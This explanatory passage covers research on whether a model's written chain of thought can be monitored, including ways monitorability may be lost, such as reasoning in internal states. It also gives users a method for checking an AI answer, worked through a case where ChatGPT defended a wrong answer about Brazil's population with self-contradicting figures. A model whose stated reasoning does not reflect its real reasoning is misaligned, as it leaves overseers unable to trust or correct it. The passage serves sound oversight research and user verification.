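According to *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), the main reason to expect written steps to reflect a model's reasoning is that models need those steps to solve hard enough tasks. The paper warns that this may not last, because developers could change the rewards used in training or build models that reason in internal states instead of words. It proposes tracking whether people can follow the text (legibility) and whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer (coverage).

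This argument is much weaker for few-shot prompting on commonsense questions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that when a user prompts a model that wasn't trained to reason to write steps, those steps are under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of its output. A question such as whether a pear floats is also rarely so hard that the model needs to write out steps to answer it.

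The two camps agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote both the paper by Barez and colleagues and the one by Korbak and colleagues, which also has authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. One can consistently hold that a chain of thought is worth monitoring for warning signs and that finding none doesn't prove the model's reasons were good.

### Checking one answer

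A user who only wants to know whether to accept a commonsense answer can avoid the question of faithfulness and check the argument itself.

1. Pick out the facts that would change the answer if they were false, and look them up outside the conversation. For everyday facts that reference works leave out, use your own knowledge. Ignore irrelevant steps.
2. Assume those facts are true and check whether the answer follows from them. Look for a missing step as well as a wrong one.
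3. Ask the reversed question in a new conversation, without mentioning the first answer.
4. Accept the answer if the facts hold, the inference is valid and the two answers are compatible. If the facts hold but point to a different answer, go with the facts. If you can't confirm a fact that the answer needs, treat the answer as a guess.

Kim and colleagues also had ChatGPT defend the wrong answer to the question about Brazil. The response was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it then gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and around 430 million for South America.

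Both figures are close to current estimates. The other response used 440 million for the continent's population, but the difference doesn't matter here, because Brazil would have more than two thirds of the total only if South America had fewer than 320 million people.

The inference fails because 213 is about 50% of 430, well short of 67%. The facts in the explanation support "no", although it is meant to justify "yes".

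The reversed question could be "Do at least a third of South America's people live outside Brazil?" The right answer is yes, since about half of them do. If the model says yes to both questions, its answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong. If it says yes to the first question and no to the reversed one, it is consistent but wrong both times, so the reversed question can't replace the division.

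The correct decision is to reject the model's answer and conclude that the answer is no. This required only two population figures and one division, but many participants in the experiment didn't reach that conclusion. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, including this one, contradicted themselves. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.
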